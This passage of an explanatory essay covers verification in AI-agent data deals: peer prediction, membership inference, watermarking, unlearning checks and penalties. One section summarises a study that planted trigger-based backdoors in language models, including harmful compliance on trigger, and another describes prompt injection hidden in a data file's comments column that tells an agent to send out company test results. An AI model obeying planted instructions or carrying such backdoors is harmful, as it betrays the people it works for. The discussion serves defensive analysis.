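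A large university might get such terms, but a doctoral student with an ordinary account would probably have to accept the standard ones and could only choose whether to upload the draft. According to The Insider, Mestre began winding down his projects with Claude after Anthropic's announcement and said he would switch to other models. If many scientists did the same, AI companies would have a commercial reason to offer better terms.

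### Agents that ask an outside laboratory

It is unclear whether any AI research agent has yet obtained data or experiments from an outside laboratory under terms agreed beforehand. The enzyme project comes close, because agents chose what to look for in the data and proposed hypotheses. But they searched existing databases, and no outside data holder had to agree to a request from Claude. NDTV reports that scientists gave the initial direction and carried out the laboratory experiments.

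Anthropic also avoided negotiating for experiments by opening its own laboratory near San Francisco, where The Insider says it is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human help. Most companies will still need outside laboratories, because building their own costs far more than paying a university for a set of measurements. An agent will find it harder to negotiate for a new experiment than for an existing file, since the two sides have to agree on who pays if the experiment fails and who may publish an unexpected result.

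## Checking that both sides keep the deal

The alloy company has paid $40,000 for measurements that may be careless or invented. The laboratory has released its table for one purpose and for one year, but it cannot see how the company uses the data. The company's problem is easier because it has the data and can test it.

### Provenance and signed measurements

A provenance record shows who took a dataset's measurements, with which instrument, and what anyone changed afterwards. Datasets in a data space already carry such records, and Turkmayali extends the idea to AI models with a "bill of data" that documents what went into training them. Sellers could use the same records to declare that data is synthetic. A data space makes claims about data easier to check but, as Turkmayali concedes, it cannot make a dataset unbiased.

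The laboratory could also have each instrument sign every reading with a secret key, so the company could detect later edits. If the instruments also numbered their readings, the company would notice any that the laboratory left out. But a signature would be poor evidence that a reading was accurate, because it would still be valid if a technician had put the wrong alloy in the tank.

### Testing a sample

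Suppose the company has already tested 20 of the 400 alloys and has not told the laboratory which ones. If the laboratory's readings for those 20 match the company's, the company has some reason to trust the other 380. In a held-out test like this, the seller never sees the results the buyer uses to check the data.

A held-out test can also distort what sellers send. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, warn that if the test data is biased, sellers have a reason to bias their own data towards it. If the company's test data all came from warm water, a laboratory that knew this might send only its warm-water readings, even though the company's ships sail in the North Atlantic.

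A company with no tests of its own could pay another laboratory to repeat some of the measurements. If the seller invented the whole table, repeating a few would probably reveal it. If it invented only 20 of the 400 readings, perhaps to replace lost samples, repeating 10 at random would include an invented one 40% of the time. The company would have to repeat 55 to have a 95% chance of including one. Genuine measurements also vary when repeated, so the contract should specify how large a difference counts as a failure.

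### Paying sellers to agree

A buyer with nothing to test a seller's data against can compare it with other sellers' data. Peer prediction does this by basing each seller's payment on how well its data agrees with the others'. Chen and colleagues apply this method to buying datasets.

Suppose the company wants to know whether alloy 212 resists seawater, and thinks the chance is 50%. Two universities can each run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the company has 40 to spend, or up to 20 for each. The payments work like this:

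1. Each university reports its result without seeing the other's.
2. The company works out what it would believe from each report alone. A report that the alloy resists seawater raises its estimate from 50% to 80%, and the opposite report lowers it to 20%.
3. For each possible answer, the company multiplies the two estimates and divides by its original estimate, then adds up the results. If both universities report that the alloy resists seawater, the total is 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 1.36. If they disagree, it is 0.64.
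4. The company takes the logarithm of the total and rescales it, so that the highest possible score earns 20 and the lowest earns nothing. With only two possible scores, each university gets 20 if they agree and nothing if they don't.

Two honest universities agree 68% of the time, so each expects a payment of 13.6. A university that reported the opposite of its result would expect 6.4, so honesty pays best if the other university is honest. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, because the average payment measures how much one dataset reveals about the other, and tampering can only reduce that.

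The guarantee that a seller cannot gain by lying is weaker than it sounds, because a flat fee would also satisfy it. Chen and colleagues therefore look for a stronger property, under which a seller loses money by sending data that would change the buyer's conclusion. They say that for some averages, the payment catches copied or withheld readings but may miss other changes. Their formula seems to catch more than that, because the score depends on both sellers' averages.

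A larger problem is that a university could skip the test and invent a result. The invented result would match the other university's half the time, so the university would expect to earn 10, only 3.6 less than an honest university. If the test costs 5, inventing the result is more profitable. The company would have to raise the maximum payment to about 28 before running the test paid better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no data can earn money this way, and can earn more by using several fake accounts, because the payments in their scheme are never negative.

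*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and Chen, 2025) addresses the cost of honest work with a different measure of agreement. This measure rewards sellers for submitting more genuine data and needs weaker assumptions about how the data is distributed. Clinton, Zeng and Chen tested it in simulations and on real text and images. Like the earlier method, it relies on other sellers being honest.

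For data that arrives every day, such as the harbour readings, Chen and colleagues propose paying sellers a day late. The buyer compares a seller's Monday readings with the other sellers' readings for both Monday and Tuesday. Genuine readings should fit the others' Monday readings better, so a seller gains little by sending typical values every day. But the method assumes that each day's conditions are independent of the last, which is doubtful in a harbour.

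### When agreement misleads

If the two universities agree in advance to report that the alloy resists seawater, each gets 20 instead of an expected 13.6, and neither has to run a test. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) shows that honest reporting under peer prediction can remain stable against colluding groups up to a certain size, but not against larger ones. Side payments make collusion easier. Members who gain can compensate those who lose, so a scheme only has to raise the group's total earnings (*It Takes Two*, 2024).

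People may also settle on false answers without planning to. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which people recruited online repeatedly played a simple version of the game. They gave fewer truthful reports than people who had no financial reason to be honest. The players had only two possible reports, so the result may not apply to large datasets, where it is harder to coordinate on a lie.

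Data from honest sellers can match and still be wrong. If both universities bought mislabelled reference samples from the same supplier, their results could match perfectly, and the company would pay both in full for data with the same error. Chen and colleagues' method assumes that the datasets are related only through what the buyer wants to learn, and a shared error breaks that assumption.

*Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that if the other sellers supply no data for comparison, a seller can earn as much from invented data as from real data. This is a serious limit for the alloy laboratory, whose measurements are valuable largely because nobody else has them. Peer prediction is better suited to sensor readings and other data that many sellers can supply cheaply.

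### Poisoned documents

A dishonest seller might want to change what the buyer's model does. In data poisoning, someone plants examples in training data to cause a particular behaviour, often only when a chosen trigger phrase appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger training sets dilute the effect.

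Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Some of the training documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest models, which saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

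The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned, or further trained, existing models. They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results mean that a buyer who checks only a sample of a large dataset could easily miss the poisoned documents. Suppose an AI company buys a million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and reads 1,000 at random. It has a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would need to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance. If the same 250 were in a set of 2,500, reading 30 would give it that chance. The company would also have to recognise the poison. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a seller could write something that looked ordinary. Testing the finished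 model may not help either, because it behaves normally without the trigger.

The figure of 250 makes the danger to buyers look more certain than it is. Souly and colleagues did not show that the behaviour survives the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and in one experiment extra training on clean data slowly weakened it. They also tested only a few simple behaviours. The alloy company's model would predict corrosion rates from a table of numbers, and experiments on language models are little help in estimating how many false readings would corrupt it. Buyers of large amounts of text should still screen every document with software and record which seller supplied it.

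### Instructions hidden in the data

A delivered file can also contain text written for the buyer's agent. A comments column might include an instruction to send the company's own test results to an outside address, and an agent that could not distinguish it from its principal's instructions might comply. This is called prompt injection. Turkmayali lists it, along with data leaks and impersonation, among the risks when agents access outside systems.

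Poisoned data affects a model through training, but a hidden instruction can work as soon as an agent reads the file. Checking a sample of rows offers little protection, since one hidden instruction in 400 rows may be enough. It is safer to limit what the agent can do while it reads. The agent should have no access to the company's e-mail, wallet or other data, and ordinary software should accept only results in a fixed format from it.

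### What the laboratory can check

The laboratory has four main ways to stop or detect misuse of its table:

| Method | When the laboratory must act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and audit | Before delivery and during the audit | Copies the company hides from the auditor |
| Marked records | Before delivery | Uses that leave no trace of the mark |
| Statistical test for training | Once it suspects training | All misuse except training, and some of that |
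| Computation at the laboratory | Throughout | What the company infers from the results |

The first three depend on a contract, because proof of misuse is little use if the company never promised to avoid it. The contract can also give an auditor the right to inspect the company's files and logs. In a data space, the infrastructure records who exchanged what, under which policy and for what stated purpose, and the auditor can start from that record. However, it does not cover what an engineer later does with a copy on a laptop.

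If the company uses the table to design a second alloy, there may be no model for the laboratory to examine. The laboratory would have to rely on an audit, a former employee, or a patent application that seems to draw on the table to detect this use.

### Statistical tests for training

Language models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text that was not in their training data. A membership inference test uses this difference to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers often score such tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

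In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models to properly evaluate one of the strongest tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. When a model had gone through its training data once, as is common, the test's score stayed below 0.7. For their largest model, with a billion parameters, it was 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. On a smaller model, the test scored 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much.

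Other tests combine the weak signals from many records to judge a whole dataset. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these methods on 25 models, and the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). That figure depends on which cases they chose, and they counted uncertain results as failures, so a laboratory should not expect the same accuracy in a particular dispute.

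The false positives are more worrying. In one set of trials on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, the method called LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged a collection of school mathematics problems as training data at all three model sizes. It also flagged data from two other collections that the model had not been trained on, at all three sizes, so six of its nine positive results were wrong. It was right in 12 of these 18 cases, while a test that always answered "not trained" would have been right in 15.

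This method compares the disputed data with similar data that the model has certainly not seen. If the two sets differ in style or difficulty, that difference can look like evidence of training. The method did much better in a controlled trial with closely matched sets, giving 28 correct answers out of 32. The laboratory could prepare for such a test by withholding a random part of its data, but it has only 400 alloys, and the researchers used more than 1,000 texts in each set.

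Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, object more generally that to show a test rarely accuses innocent companies, the laboratory would have to know how the same model would behave if it had been trained without the disputed data. Only the company could retrain the model to find out, and for a large model that would be extremely expensive. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often also flag data that closely resembles the training data. If another university had sold the company readings for nearly identical alloys, the test might wrongly flag the laboratory's table.

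*idSCD* (2026), which proposes such a test that examines a model's internal workings, cautions that the results should be treated as statistical evidence rather than definitive proof, especially in legal disputes.

### Marked records

The laboratory can get much better evidence if it marks the data before delivery. Suppose it picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random and includes it in the file. Later it checks which of the codes the company's model assigns the highest probability. If the model was not trained on the file, the chosen code has at most a one in 1,000 chance of coming first. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach because it limits false accusations and doesn't require retraining the model. They also accept as evidence long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

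A visible code is easy to delete, so researchers have looked for subtler marks. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) hides them in invisible characters. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang choose 250 random pairs of words and have a language model lightly edit the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They ask the suspect model to write 20,000 exam questions and count how often the paired words appear together.

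Huang and colleagues detected the mark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs, with a false accusation rate of at most 5%. Two rival methods with the same access to the model succeeded in 36 and 10 runs. The mark also remained detectable when it made up less than 5% of the training text. These tests used models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for three passes, so they give less evidence about text that a much larger model sees once. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2025) report detecting marked text that made up less than 0.001% of a training set, but their method needs the probabilities a model assigns to words, which AI companies often keep private.

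Marking works better for articles than for measurements. The laboratory could vary the last digit of each reading, within the margin of error, so that every buyer gets a slightly different table. If a copy appeared elsewhere, the laboratory could tell from the digits who had leaked it, unless someone had rounded them off. A made-up alloy in the table would be harder to remove, but it might mislead an honest engineer. The laboratory also needs access to the company's model to look for any mark. If the model never leaves the company, the contract has to provide that access.

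### Sending the computation to the data

The laboratory could avoid much of the detection problem by never handing over the table. The company would send a program, the laboratory would run it on its own server, and only the results would leave. EU law already requires this approach, called compute-to-data, for some reuse of health data. According to Turkmayali, the data spaces genome.de and sphin-X are implementing it.

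The laboratory then has to decide which results may leave the server. Even one result, such as the corrosion rate of the best alloy, may be most of what the company wanted, and a program could hide the whole table in its output as a long list of decimals. If the company takes away a model it trained on the server, the model may reveal some of its training data. The laboratory can limit the size and number of the results, but stricter limits make the data less useful.

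The company's program may also reveal to the laboratory which alloys the company is planning. Running the program in a secure enclave could hide it, though weaknesses in the hardware could still expose it. For a single table worth 60, a contract may be cheaper. The approach makes more sense for a hospital, which can spread the cost of a secure server over many projects and cannot undo a leak of patient records.

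### Proving that a model has forgotten

When the year ends, the company can delete the file, but the laboratory has no way to confirm that no copy remains. Removing the data's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the file. Each record slightly adjusts many of the model's parameters, and later training adjusts them again, so no single part of the model contains the data on alloy 212.

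Retraining from the start without the data removes its influence, but can take a lot of computation. Machine unlearning methods try to reach a similar result with less computation by altering the existing model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides the ways of checking these methods into tests of the model's behavior and tests of its parameters.

A company could easily fake deletion by training its model to answer badly when asked about the laboratory's alloys, while leaving the rest of what it learned intact. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that a deception aimed at checks of a model's answers succeeded about 97% of the time. Their own check, which compares the model's inner workings before and after deletion, rejected more than 99% of these fakes. But it requires the company to hand over both versions of the model, and the company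 could still keep a copy of the first.

The laboratory would also need a standard for proving that its data had been deleted from a model. The obvious standard is that the company could have produced the same model without that data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) questions whether this is well defined, because someone may be able to find other training examples that would have led to the same model. An auditor would therefore need evidence of how the company trained the model, as well as the model itself. If deletion matters a lot, the laboratory should probably forbid training from the start.

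### How large a penalty must be

Suppose the company could gain 30 by using the measurements for a second alloy, and the laboratory would detect this one time in ten. If the company is caught, it has to give up the gain and pay a penalty. Misuse does not pay as long as

0.9 × 30 ≤ 0.1 × penalty,

so the penalty must be at least 270. If the company could keep the 30 even when caught, it would have to be 300. In general, for a chance of detection p, the penalty must be at least the gain multiplied by (1 − p)/p:

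| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2,970 |
| 10% | 270 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 3.3 |

A penalty of 270 is nearly seven times the price of the data. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce agreed penalties far above the likely loss, so the laboratory may be unable to collect the full 270. Better detection reduces the penalty needed, which is one reason to pay for audits and marks.

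False accusations raise the required penalty again, and a larger penalty cannot make up for a test that barely separates honest companies from dishonest ones. Suppose the laboratory's test catches 10% of companies that misuse the data but also accuses 5% of those that don't. Because honest companies now risk the penalty too, it has to reach 540 before honesty is the better choice. At that level, an honest company expects to lose 27 to false accusations, more than the 20 it gains from buying the data at 40, so it would refuse the deal.

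### Reputation, deposits and escrow

A penalty does not deter a company that expects to avoid paying it. With a deposit, the company gives the money to a neutral third party before it receives the data, and gets it back if no misuse is found by an agreed date. The laboratory would not have to collect the penalty from the company. But at 5% interest, depositing 270 for a year costs the company 13.5, which is most of its gain from the deal.

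Reputation can replace part of the deposit. If the company would lose ten later deals worth 20 each, or 200 in total, after being caught, a deposit of 70 would cover the rest. This works only if other data holders hear about the misuse and believe it.

Escrow mainly protects the company. The third party holds the price of 40 until another laboratory has repeated a sample of the measurements, and returns it to the company if too many of the results don't match. The seller has to wait for its money, perhaps for a year, and somebody has to decide borderline cases. Software can release a payment automatically, but it cannot check whether a piece of metal has corroded.

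Strangers who deal only once particularly need such arrangements. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models researchers who promise to favour each other's papers in peer review. If they deal once and neither can see what the other did, each gains by breaking the promise, so nobody should make one. Since such deals do happen, the paper concludes that cheating must harm the cheater in some way outside the deal. Honest trade between two unfamiliar agents also depends on cheating having such a consequence.

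All three protections are weaker if an agent can cheaply replace its identity:

- An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name and lose nothing. It can also trade with its own accounts to build a false record, much as some x402 users sent payments in circles.
- A deposit protects the laboratory only up to the amount paid in. If the misuse comes to light after the deposit has gone back, there may be nobody left to sue.
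- A seller that fails the check in escrow can try again elsewhere. The seller with 20 invented readings had a 40% chance of being caught by a sample of 10. If it approaches three companies under different names, it has a 94% chance of selling the table to at least one.

Peer prediction has the same weakness, which Chen and colleagues avoid by assuming that the buyer can verify every seller's identity.

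The remedy is to make someone who cannot easily disappear answer for broken deals. A credential that ties an agent to a legally responsible company, as IDSA proposes, would let the laboratory count the company's past conduct against its next agent. Companies can also hide behind new subsidiaries, but setting one up takes more time and money than starting another copy of a program. The laboratory could ask unfamiliar companies for a large deposit and reduce it as they complete deals, though this would make data more expensive for honest newcomers.
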